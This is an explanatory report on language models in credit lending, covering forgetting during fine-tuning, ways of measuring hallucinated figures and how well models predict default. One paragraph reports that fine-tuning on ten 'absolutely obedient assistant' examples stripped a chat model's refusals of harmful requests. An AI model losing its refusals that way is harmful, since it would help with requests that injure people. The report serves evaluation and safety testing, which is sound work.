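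The errors also spread to similarly worded tasks. After the model learned a reasoning task with unknown facts, its accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording, but by only about 6 or 7 points on tasks with different wording. Similarity in meaning made little difference. Credit files use many standard phrases, so errors might spread easily between credit tasks.

Fine-tuning on kinds of facts that were entirely new to the model damaged its earlier knowledge more than fine-tuning on kinds it had already partly learned. A lender's internal risk grades would be entirely new to most models because they don't appear in public text. Replacing a few familiar facts with new ones did little damage when the other familiar facts of that kind stayed in the training set, but much more when the researchers removed those too.

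Kaplan and colleagues propose that forgetting comes instead from interference between similar names. They taught a model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it learned a million new facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places it had known was 39 points below its peak. With random codes, the drop was never more than 4 points, however many facts it learned.

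A simple model of memory accounts for this. Suppose the network represents each name as a list of numbers and uses that list to look up an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" strengthens the link from Bergadena's list to Greece. It also changes the answer for Milan:

push on Milan towards Greece ≈ η × (strength of the correction) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan)

Enough of these pushes can make the model answer Greece instead of Italy for Milan. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so it pushes less. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two mixtures of code and name, and 10.3 points for realistic names. The drop was larger for names that overlapped more with real cities.

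This result counts against two other explanations. If the model had run out of capacity to store facts, random codes should have displaced old facts too. And the form of the name shouldn't have mattered if learning unknown facts had only taught the model to answer when it didn't know. Attention and name overlap could both contribute, since the two research groups varied different things in their experiments.

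A lender would face the greatest danger where new names resemble old ones. Suppose a bank replaces its "Flexi Business Loan" with a "Flexi Business Loan Plus" and fine-tunes a model on the new terms. The model might give the new interest rate for the older loan, which thousands of customers still have. Customer numbers should cause less interference if they behave like the random codes.

### Is the knowledge erased or only out of reach?

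A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the relevant knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a new model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and teaching it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

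The researchers next briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for a model taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for one taken from the end of training. Practising on some facts could not have restored others that had disappeared, so the model had kept most of the facts but lost the ability to use them in its answers.

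Longer fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge itself. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon almost stopped using the other half in their output, but they lost the ability to interpret those rules in their input only after orders of magnitude more training.

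The two losses also responded differently to the learning rate, η. The number of steps needed to suppress the unused rules scaled with 1/η, and the number needed to erase them scaled with 1/η². With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression would take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. Erasure slows more because it comes from random movements in the weights, which partly cancel out, while suppression comes from a steady push in one direction.

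In a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone, the gap was shorter. The model largely stopped producing French well before 100 steps, and its ability to represent French text then deteriorated. It recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced the language before this deterioration, but relearned it much less well if they did so afterwards. Tests on two small code-writing models showed a similar separation only in some cases.

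Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can fail to use facts it still holds. When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, training shifts the model's internal representations of old and new subjects in the same direction. This shift makes the model favour new answers over old ones, although the differences between the old facts remain largely intact. Separate changes to individual facts build up more slowly and cause permanent loss. In a model trained on invented biographies, the collapse in recall disappeared when Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift.

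Sometimes the old facts came back as training on new facts continued. Credit labels are an extreme case of concentrated answers, since every record ends in "good" or "bad", so a similar shift seems plausible. But a lender should not count on the old facts coming back on their own. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues saw this only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, whereas the details in a borrower's record are supposed to predict the label.

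These experiments suggest that fine-tuning first makes knowledge hard to reach and later erases it. No one knows how long the first stage lasts in a large commercial model. A wrong debt-to-income ratio is equally unhelpful to a banker in either stage, but the stage affects how hard the model is to repair. A few examples may restore a skill that is hard to reach, but if the skill has been erased, the lender would have to teach it again or return to the original model.

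### What could a credit model lose?

None of these studies measured forgetting in a model fine-tuned on credit data. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model. A lender can use the studies to help decide what to test, but not to estimate how much knowledge a credit model of 2026 would lose.

Fine-tuning on credit data could easily weaken a model's ability to calculate. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-7B's average on six reasoning tests, one of them in mathematics, fell from 58.73 to 40.38. Zheng and colleagues trained the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, including mathematical reasoning. Accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then recovered during later training, so anyone who tests a model only at the end could miss a serious temporary failure or mistake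 it for a permanent one.

A fine-tuned model may also stop following ordinary instructions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to estimate the nutritional content of meals. When a user described a meal in a different language from the training data, the original model replied in the user's language, but the fine-tuned model did not. A credit model trained only on English records might likewise answer a Spanish-speaking applicant in English.

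A model can stop refusing requests after very little training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant, and its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. Refusing a harmful request is different from declining to state an income when the payslip is missing. But a lender that fine-tunes a model only on complete files, where every question has an answer, should check whether the model still abstains on incomplete ones.

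A model could also forget what it learned from past downturns. Suppose a lender trains a model on records that include a recession and later updates it using only recent years, when few borrowers defaulted. Training on the new records would not penalise the model for losing the patterns that predicted default in the recession. This resembles the experiment with half the grammar rules, in which the unused rules disappeared from the model's output first and from its internal representations much later. The lender might not notice the loss until the next recession, unless it kept the old records and tested the updated model on them.

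Average scores can hide such losses. *HyperRepair* (2026) notes that a model may improve on some examples while getting worse on others. If a model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, it may have learned ten new answers and lost ten old ones, and all ten lost answers could concern self-employed applicants. The lender has to compare the answers question by question to find out.

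## How are false outputs measured, and how common are they?

The simplest way to measure false outputs is to ask a model questions with known answers and count its mistakes, but this requires a rule for what counts as a mistake. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on questions about company filings and accepted any figure within 2% of the right one. Wang also accepted figures that were off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because one model may write 7% where another writes 0.07, or thousands where another writes millions. This is reasonable for percentages, but a lender can't accept a reported loss of €120 for a company that lost €120,000. Wang therefore repeated the main comparison with such doubtful matches counted as errors and reached the same conclusions.

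An answer key also can't reveal a false step behind a correct answer, such as the wrong mortgage limit in Pesaranghader and Li's example. No key exists for a new applicant's file, so lenders also need methods that work without one.

### Checking each claim against the source

A credit memo has no single correct wording, so evaluators compare its claims with the documents it is based on. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, a 2025 paper on language models for finance, uses another language model for this comparison and prompts it to split an answer into short claims and label each one supported, contradicted, unsupported or ambiguous. The hallucination rate is the share of claims labeled contradicted or unsupported.

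Suppose a memo makes 20 claims, of which 15 are supported, one is contradicted, one is unsupported and three are ambiguous. The hallucination rate is 2/20, or 10%. The paper's faithfulness score counts ambiguous claims as faithful, so it is 18/20, or 90%. If all three ambiguous claims are false, the real hallucination rate is 25%.

The rate of false outputs can also be much lower per claim than per memo. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a memo with 20 claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

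This method misses omissions, and it flags true statements that come from outside the file. The checking model also makes mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured these mistakes with *PHANTOM*, a set of questions about the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They had a language model write nine kinds of false answers and tested a checker on them. The checker missed 5.3% of the false statements about regulation and 6.8% of the false numbers, but 38.2% of the reasoning errors. It caught small changes to a correct answer more reliably than large rewrites.

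The checker classified 80.2% of all answers correctly. About 89% of the answers were hallucinations, so a program that flagged every answer would have done better. A revised prompt raised the checker's accuracy to 95.6%, but it also gave the checker the correct answer, which a lender would not have. PHANTOM's original answers are also weak test material because the false ones average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0, so a checker could do fairly well just by flagging long answers.

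Rankings that rely on automatic checkers share those checkers' problems. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known ranking for summaries run by the software company Vectara. They note that models often add unsupported or contradictory statements even when given the source document.

A simpler check searches a summary for amounts of money and looks for each one in the source. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, point out that this finds an invented "USD 1.3 billion" but misses an invented "growth of 11%". It also can't check claims that contain no figures, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

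Even the simple search showed that fine-tuning made false outputs much more common. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing and had it summarise 240 texts. The share of summaries containing an invented amount of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. The fine-tuned models inserted stock figures such as "USD 3.3 billion" into summaries of unrelated texts. Further training on financial questions and calculations did not stop the model from inserting amounts that did not belong, and the share rose to 90.8% (the paper's abstract gives 98%).

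Another version, trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing, had a lower hallucination rate of 64.6%. But it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures. A hallucination rate can fall because a model has become less useful, so evaluators also need to measure how much of the task it completes.

### Restoring hidden figures

Company reports contain thousands of carefully checked figures, which *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses as the correct answers in a test of language models. The researchers took annual reports filed in 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, a group of large US firms. They hid one figure in a sentence, gave the model the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences, and asked it to restore the figure. If the sentence gives revenue growth, for example, the model has to find the revenue for both years and calculate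 the change.

The main test has 2,406 figures from 453 companies. The table shows error rates for six of the 16 models, with the number of figures of each type in brackets.

| Model | All figures | Direct lookup (1,606) | One measure compared, e.g. across years (635) | Two measures combined (135) | Three or more measures (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 17.4% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
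| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.8% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 52.2% | 50.1% | 56.3% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.0% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 46.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 45.9% | 100.0% |

Claude's overall rate doesn't match its results by type, which give an overall rate of 7% or 8%, so at least one of its figures is probably a misprint.

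Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors increase with the complexity of the reasoning. This is true of GPT-4.1, but Gemini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B all made fewer errors when combining two measures than when looking up a single number. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that even the best models fail on 10% to 20% of the hardest calculations. That estimate is based on ten figures, of which Gemini got one wrong and Claude two.

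Some errors are less serious than others. Gemini gave the right number 97.8% of the time, and most of its errors were in the unit, where leaving out a dollar sign counts as a mistake. Llama-3.3-70B often left out the scale, giving "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting the scale alone would raise its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

One case resembles a problem a credit analyst might face. A property fund had bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and the models had to fill in the missing price of the fund's stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. A table elsewhere showed that the venture had a mortgage of about $40 million, which left about $22 million of equity, and the fund's share cost $20.2 million. Only Gemini worked this out. The wrong answer came from correct figures and arithmetic, so a check that only looked for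 each input in the source would have passed it.

The test may also slightly understate or overstate error rates. The researchers kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a reader could restore it, which may have removed cases that those three models find hard. But in a pilot, human experts disagreed with the three models on 11 of 287 such figures. If the main test has the same share, nearly 4% of its figures cannot be restored from the text, and an error rate of 4% could be close to the best possible.

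### Asking the same question again

When there is no answer key, a lender can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns this into a number. The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "a loss of €120,000" and "the company lost €120k" count as the same answer. It then calculates:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

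Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Suppose a model answers ten times, and six answers give a loss of €120,000, three a profit of €120,000 and one a loss of €75,000. With natural logarithms, the three groups add about 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so H is about 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten answers matched and about 2.30 if they all differed. A high value suggests that the model may be guessing.

A model that repeats the same wrong answer also gets 0, and Wang measured how often this happens. The main dataset was FinQA, a set of questions written by financial analysts about the filings of S&P 500 companies. A typical question involves finding one to three figures and calculating a change, a ratio or a share. Three open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered about 6,100 questions. Wang then had them answer eight more times, with some randomness in word choice, and called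 the original answer confident if all eight new ones agreed with it. To save computing time, Wang did this for every wrong answer but only a sample of the right ones, which were weighted to represent the rest.

| Model | Correct answers | Confident answers | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | about 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% |

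Qwen3-8B was right most often, but it was also the most likely to repeat a wrong answer every time. Most of the confident errors were either wrong calculations from the right figures or figures taken from the wrong row or period. Another 11% to 12% had the wrong sign, such as a loss reported as a profit.

### Signals inside the model

The probabilities a model gives to its own tokens are another possible warning sign. A lender can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "true" as a score, called P(True). Both methods take little compute, but neither worked well on confident errors. The best of these output signals had a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

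Wang's alternative was a probe, a small formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers. Wang took the lists from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over the answer to get a single list, h. The probe then calculates:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This training does not change the language model.

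On confident FinQA answers, the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, 0.76 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores were 0.13 to 0.15 higher than those of the best signal taken from the model's output, and the difference was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. A version of the probe that used only the model's state before it began to answer still reached 0.70 to 0.73, so some of the information the probe uses to predict errors comes from the question and its context.

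Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and it still reached about 0.63 on a sample of all answers. The probe must have relied on surface features of the text, such as its length or wording. That makes 0.63 a better baseline here than chance, which is 0.5, and the result for Llama-3.1-8B is a modest gain over it.

The probe also did worse when Wang tested it on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Wang used FinQA and TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. When a probe was trained on one and tested on the other, its ROC-AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output signals. Probes trained and tested on TAT-QA scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher than those signals, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, too few to establish an advantage. A lender would probably need separate probes for payslips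 and company accounts, each trained on its own set of marked answers. It would also have to run the model itself, because companies that sell online access to a model don't normally expose its internal activity.

### How many errors would reviewers find?

Banks can't check every answer, so a warning signal's value depends on how many wrong answers it selects for review. If Qwen3-8B answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA, about 301 answers will be wrong. The table applies Wang's results to a bank that has time to review 200 of the 1,000 answers, assuming that the reviewer spots every error among them.

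| How the bank chooses the 200 answers | Errors found | Errors left in the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 241 |
| Lowest P(True) | 111 | 190 |
| Lowest probe score | 135 | 166 |

The probe more than doubles the number of errors found, but about 21% of the unreviewed answers are still wrong. The model would repeat about 112 of the 166 remaining errors every time, so asking again would not reveal them. A bank could use the probe to decide which answers to review first, but not to approve the answers reviewers skip.

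Wang tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. The FAITH results suggest that larger models make fewer errors on this kind of task, but nobody has shown whether a probe would catch a similar share of those errors.

### Does a new method cut hallucination by 92%?

Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, reports a much more impressive result for a method called ECLIPSE. It adds to semantic entropy a measure of whether the model used the evidence:

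ΔL = log p(answer | question, evidence) − log p(answer | question)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to an income of €4,200 without the payslip and 80% with it. ΔL is then log 80, or about 4.4. If the payslip doesn't change the probability, ΔL is 0, and the model may have ignored the payslip. ECLIPSE combines ΔL, entropy and five related measures into a single risk score.

Singha tested ECLIPSE with GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, on 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls. Each question had one correct answer and one that Singha made false by changing a number, swapping a name, reversing a claim or adding an invented fact. ECLIPSE reached a ROC-AUC of 0.89 on these 200 answers, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy alone.

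The 92% figure comes from accepting only the 30% of answers that look safest, which is 60 of the 200. With ECLIPSE, two of the accepted answers were false (3.3%), compared with 26 (43.3%) with entropy alone. ECLIPSE rejected the other 140 answers, including 42 of the 100 correct ones, but did not make the model produce fewer false statements.

The comparison is also weak because entropy alone did no better than chance. The test's design may explain this. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among new answers the model gives to a question. The true and false answers in each pair share the same question and evidence, so their entropy should be about the same. In real use, a false answer from the model itself may come with high entropy.

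If a lender accepted 90% of the answers, 44.4% of those accepted would be false with ECLIPSE and 51.1% with entropy alone, a relative reduction of only 13%. No method could get below 44.4%, because 100 of the 200 answers are false and any 180 must include at least 80 of them. Both figures depend on this even split between true and false answers, which a lender is unlikely to encounter.

Singha describes the work as a small controlled study and acknowledges that one component of ECLIPSE penalises the kind of contradictions the test contains, which may have inflated the result. The study shows that a change in probability can help identify planted errors, but a lender can't infer from it how many natural errors the method would catch in a current model.

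### Do models stop when information is missing?

None of these tests measures whether a model declines to answer when a loan file is incomplete. In May, JurisTech (2026) published a test that comes closer, although it used no loan files. JurisTech sells lending and debt-recovery software to banks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

The test has 45 multiple-choice questions. The first 15 cover general knowledge and have correct answers, which primes the model to answer. The other 30, half on science and half on finance, have no correct option. Eight models took the test twice, once with the instruction "Answer questions" and once with an instruction to answer "truthfully and honestly". The models then graded one another's answers without being told which model had written them, and another language model combined the grades.

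| Model | Neutral instruction | Truthful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Very good | Very good |
| GPT-5.5 | Very good | Good |
| Grok 4.20 | Good | Good |
| GPT-5.4 | Fair | Very good |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fair | Good |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bad | Fair |
| GLM 5.1 | Bad | Poor |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Very bad | Very bad |

On JurisTech's scale, "poor" is worse than "bad", so the instruction to be truthful helped three models and made two slightly worse. The company published no error counts, so readers can't tell how many questions separate "good" from "fair".

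An example in the style of the finance questions shows why the grading is open to dispute. The model must calculate the return on equity of a food stall that "makes $3,200 a month" after an investment of $15,000, when three brothers also have a share. The question is ambiguous because "makes" could refer to sales or profit. JurisTech objects instead that the owner's percentage is missing, but the stall's own return doesn't depend on how the family divides it. If the $3,200 is profit and the $15,000 is all the equity, the return is 256% a year. It would be reasonable for a model to state those assumptions and answer 256%, though it should also point out that none of the options is right.

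JurisTech's ranking also conflicts with other results. In an earlier JurisTech test, *Best LLM Tools for Financial Analysis 2026*, which used an AirAsia report with the quarterly profit-and-loss figures removed, GPT-5.4 did best and Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly. MiMo V2.5 Pro came last in JurisTech's newer test but second for avoiding hallucination in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. These two results may differ simply because Artificial Analysis tests knowledge of obscure facts, while JurisTech tests whether a model rejects a faulty question. JurisTech suggests instead that models may have learned to recognise Artificial Analysis's questions, some of which are public. But when the firm compared public and private questions in October 2026, the average scores of 86 models on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

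Another credit-specific check tests a model's explanation of a score. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a case in which a small model reversed the direction of three of the four risk factors it was given.

### How often do the models of 2026 hallucinate?

Independent tests of the newest models don't use loan files. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models answer factual questions from memory in business, law, health and other fields. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%.

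This rate is not the share of all answers that are false. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini was much more likely than Claude to decline a question it couldn't answer correctly.

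Models do much better when they have the relevant document. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Sporer (2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest accuracy, 88.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate, 0.08%, or two or three answers if it answered every question. The same model failed to restore 8.1% of the figures in FAITH. The two tests used different tasks and counted different things, so neither rate shows how often the model hallucinates in general.

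Even one developer's figure for one model can change quickly. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but OpenAI changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes came from fixes that made the numbers better estimates of the models' performance.

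A lender that wants an error rate for its own work could apply the FAITH method to old credit memos by hiding figures in the memos, giving the model the original loan files and counting how many figures it restores correctly. It should also remove some of the documents and count how often the model still gives a figure. The sample has to be large, because a model that makes no errors on 300 figures could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, or one false figure in every five memos of 20 figures each.

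## How well do language models predict default?

Without fine-tuning on credit data, language models generally rank borrowers less accurately than standard methods such as LightGBM. Fine-tuning closes much of the gap and can put a language model slightly ahead, although the clearest example comes from card payments, not loans.

### Nine datasets turned into text

*Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (Feng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) was an early broad test of language models. It used nine public datasets: three on credit scoring, two on fraud, two on companies in financial distress and two on insurance claims. Each case has one of two possible answers, such as "good" or "bad". The researchers usually wrote each row out in sentences when the columns had meaningful names. Some datasets have anonymous columns or too many columns to describe, so those prompts list values such as "A1: 1.0, A2: 27.67".

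They also built a model called CALM by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2, which has about 7 billion parameters, on some 45,000 examples from six of the datasets. They kept the other three out of training to test whether what CALM learned would carry over to them.

### How a useless model scores 99.9%

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. On the Credit Card Fraud dataset, the standard version of Llama 2 had an accuracy of 0.999 by labeling every transaction "legitimate". Only 0.17% of the transactions in the original data are fraudulent, so a model can be right almost every time without catching any fraud. Bloomz, another open model, labeled every transaction fraudulent and had an accuracy of 0.001.

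The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) exposes such models:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of frauds the model catches, FN the number it misses, FP the number of false alarms and TN the number of legitimate transactions it passes. A perfect model has an MCC of 1, and random guessing gets about 0. If a model gives the same answer for every transaction, the formula becomes 0/0, which researchers count as 0. Llama 2 and Bloomz both scored 0.

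Another common measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on which class counts as positive. The table compares two imaginary models on 1,000 transactions, two of them fraudulent.

| Model | Accuracy | F1, fraud as positive | F1, legitimate as positive | MCC |
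|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0.998 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Flags 20 transactions, including both frauds | 0.982 | 0.18 | 0.991 | 0.31 |

Only the second model is useful, but it has the lower accuracy, and also the lower F1 if legitimate transactions count as positive. Feng and colleagues counted the larger class as positive, so their F1 scores are a poor measure of how well a model finds fraud or default.

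### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning raised the MCC on all four imbalanced datasets that CALM had trained on, but not on the two that were left out of its training.

| Dataset | Llama 2 chat | CALM | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Fraud | no usable answers | 0.151 | 0.167 |
| ccFraud | −0.020 | 0.192 | 0.344 |
| Taiwanese company distress | −0.016 | 0.046 | not reported |
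| Travel insurance claims | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.154 |
| Polish bankruptcies (new to CALM) | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.569 |
| PortoSeguro insurance claims (new to CALM) | −0.009 | −0.013 | 0.728 (rebalanced data) |

CALM came closest to a specialist model on Credit Card Fraud, but that result depends on very few fraud cases. Llama 2 called every transaction legitimate and was right 99.9% of the time, so the test of 3,418 transactions can't have contained more than five frauds. The specialist scores come from other papers, which may have used different test cases.

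On German Credit, a classic dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the best specialist model had an accuracy of 0.804 and CALM had 0.565. Labeling every applicant in the test set "good" would have given an accuracy of about 0.66, which is higher than CALM's even though CALM had trained on other applicants from the same dataset.

Feng and colleagues also report Miss, the share of cases in which a model gives no usable answer. On loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, Miss rose from 0 before fine-tuning to 0.286 afterwards. This fits the definition of forgetting, because the model lost the ability to answer in the required form. It lost little skill at prediction, because the original model's accuracy of 0.809 was about what it would have got by predicting repayment every time. If the reported accuracy counts unanswered cases as errors, the fine-tuned model, CALM, was right in about 80% of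 the cases it answered, which is no better.

### Ranking real borrowers

Lenders need a ranking of borrowers more than a yes or no. Besides ROC-AUC, some studies report KS, which compares the share of defaulters with the share of repaying borrowers at or above each risk threshold and takes the largest gap. In the earlier ROC-AUC example with five borrowers, both defaulters and one of the three who repaid had a predicted risk of at least 30%. The gap at that threshold is 100% − 33%, or 67 points, and no other threshold gives a larger one, so KS is 67%. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports a KS of 28.8% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, and 40.4% for XGBoost on the same loans.

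*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes gradient-boosted trees as often the strongest machine-learning benchmark in credit risk, which makes them a fair comparison for language models.

AlMarri et al. compared language models with LightGBM on about 396,000 LendingClub loans, a fifth of them used for testing. Without fine-tuning or examples, Gemma-2-9B had a ROC-AUC of 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, a worse ranking than LightGBM produced alone.

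Even these scores may overstate how well the language models predict default. The inputs included LendingClub's risk grade and the interest rate it had set, both of which already reflect its assessment of the borrower. A model could get a decent score just by following the grade.

Fine-tuning made a large difference in a study of Chilean consumer loans. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Credit Risk?*, Beas and Díaz (2024) used confidential records that banks had submitted to the country's financial regulator. Their sample had 10,000 borrowers, 10% of whom defaulted, each described by ten variables such as recent late payments and debt-to-income ratio. They ran the test ten times, each time training on 1,000 borrowers and testing on 1,000 others.

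| Model | Best ROC-AUC without fine-tuning | Best ROC-AUC with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.734 | 0.803 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.700 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.736 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4o | 0.753 | not tested |

Logistic regression scored 0.791 and LightGBM 0.817. The best fine-tuned models came within about 0.015 of LightGBM, which is less than the study's margins of error. But LightGBM also had only 1,000 training cases each time, while the regulator's data covered 16.8 million loans at the end of 2020. LightGBM would probably outperform the fine-tuned models for a lender with more records, because tree-based models tend to gain more from extra data.

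LendNova, the Canadian system that turns credit bureau records into plain English, came fairly close to matching the bureau's own credit score, an industry standard. In Shamsi and colleagues' comparison, the bureau's score had a ROC-AUC of about 0.8, and LendNova was 3.63% behind after six rounds of development, which puts it at about 0.77. LendNova uses FinBERT, a small language model, to turn text into lists of numbers, and a separate network to convert those numbers into a risk estimate. Like Nubank's nuFormer, it produces scores, not text about the borrower.

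### Tests on the models of 2026

Newer general-purpose language models have not outperformed tree-based models on tabular data. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 2,000 credit card customers and 12 examples with known outcomes. The model's ROC-AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

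Adding the random forest's predicted probability to the prompt raised Claude's score to 0.78. Giving Claude's answers to the random forest left the forest's score essentially unchanged, so Claude appears to have found nothing in the table that the random forest had missed.

Datta and Prahallad recommend the combination because it caught 49% of defaulters, compared with 37% for the random forest alone. But making the random forest less strict is a cheaper way to catch more defaulters. When the researchers gave defaulters more weight in its training, its F1 on a larger test set rose from 0.458 to 0.538, slightly above the combination's 0.524.

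GPT-3.5, an older model, also improved when its prompt included XGBoost's prediction. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, its ROC-AUC on LendingClub loans rose from 0.553 to 0.585. It reached 0.627 when the prompt also asked for a discussion among imaginary credit experts, but XGBoost alone scored 0.643.

The most recent evidence comes from Visa. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on billions of payment records. The task was to find rare "positive" transactions. Visa does not define "positive", so the results do not directly measure loan default. The researchers measured how many positive transactions each model caught when all were allowed the same small share of false alarms.

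| Model | Positive transactions caught |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6.5% |
| LightGBM | 8.1% |
| Visa's production model | 37.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B | 38.3% |
| Production model and fine-tuned Llama combined | 45.9% |

The tree models did badly here partly because the data include more than 50 million merchants, which they received only as code numbers. Visa's own model is a better baseline, and the fine-tuned model barely beat it. Combining the two gave a larger gain, because each caught about 8% of the positive transactions that the other missed. This differs from the LendingClub result, where the language model added nothing.

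Dou and colleagues also tested leading models on 10,000 transactions without fine-tuning them. None of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, caught any of the positive transactions at the permitted false-alarm rate. Their scores still carried some information. GPT-6 Astra separated the two groups most clearly, with an average score of 0.26 for positive transactions and 0.09 for the rest. But it gave the 10,000 transactions only 266 different scores, which makes it hard to pick out the few riskiest. Newer generations ranked transactions better overall, so general-purpose models may yet become useful for this task.

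### Does free text add information?

All the default studies above gave language models mostly the kind of information found in a table. Language models should have an advantage in reading text, such as a borrower's explanation of what a loan is for. AlMarri et al. removed the borrower's job title and the loan's title to keep the comparison with LightGBM fair, so their test could not show this advantage.

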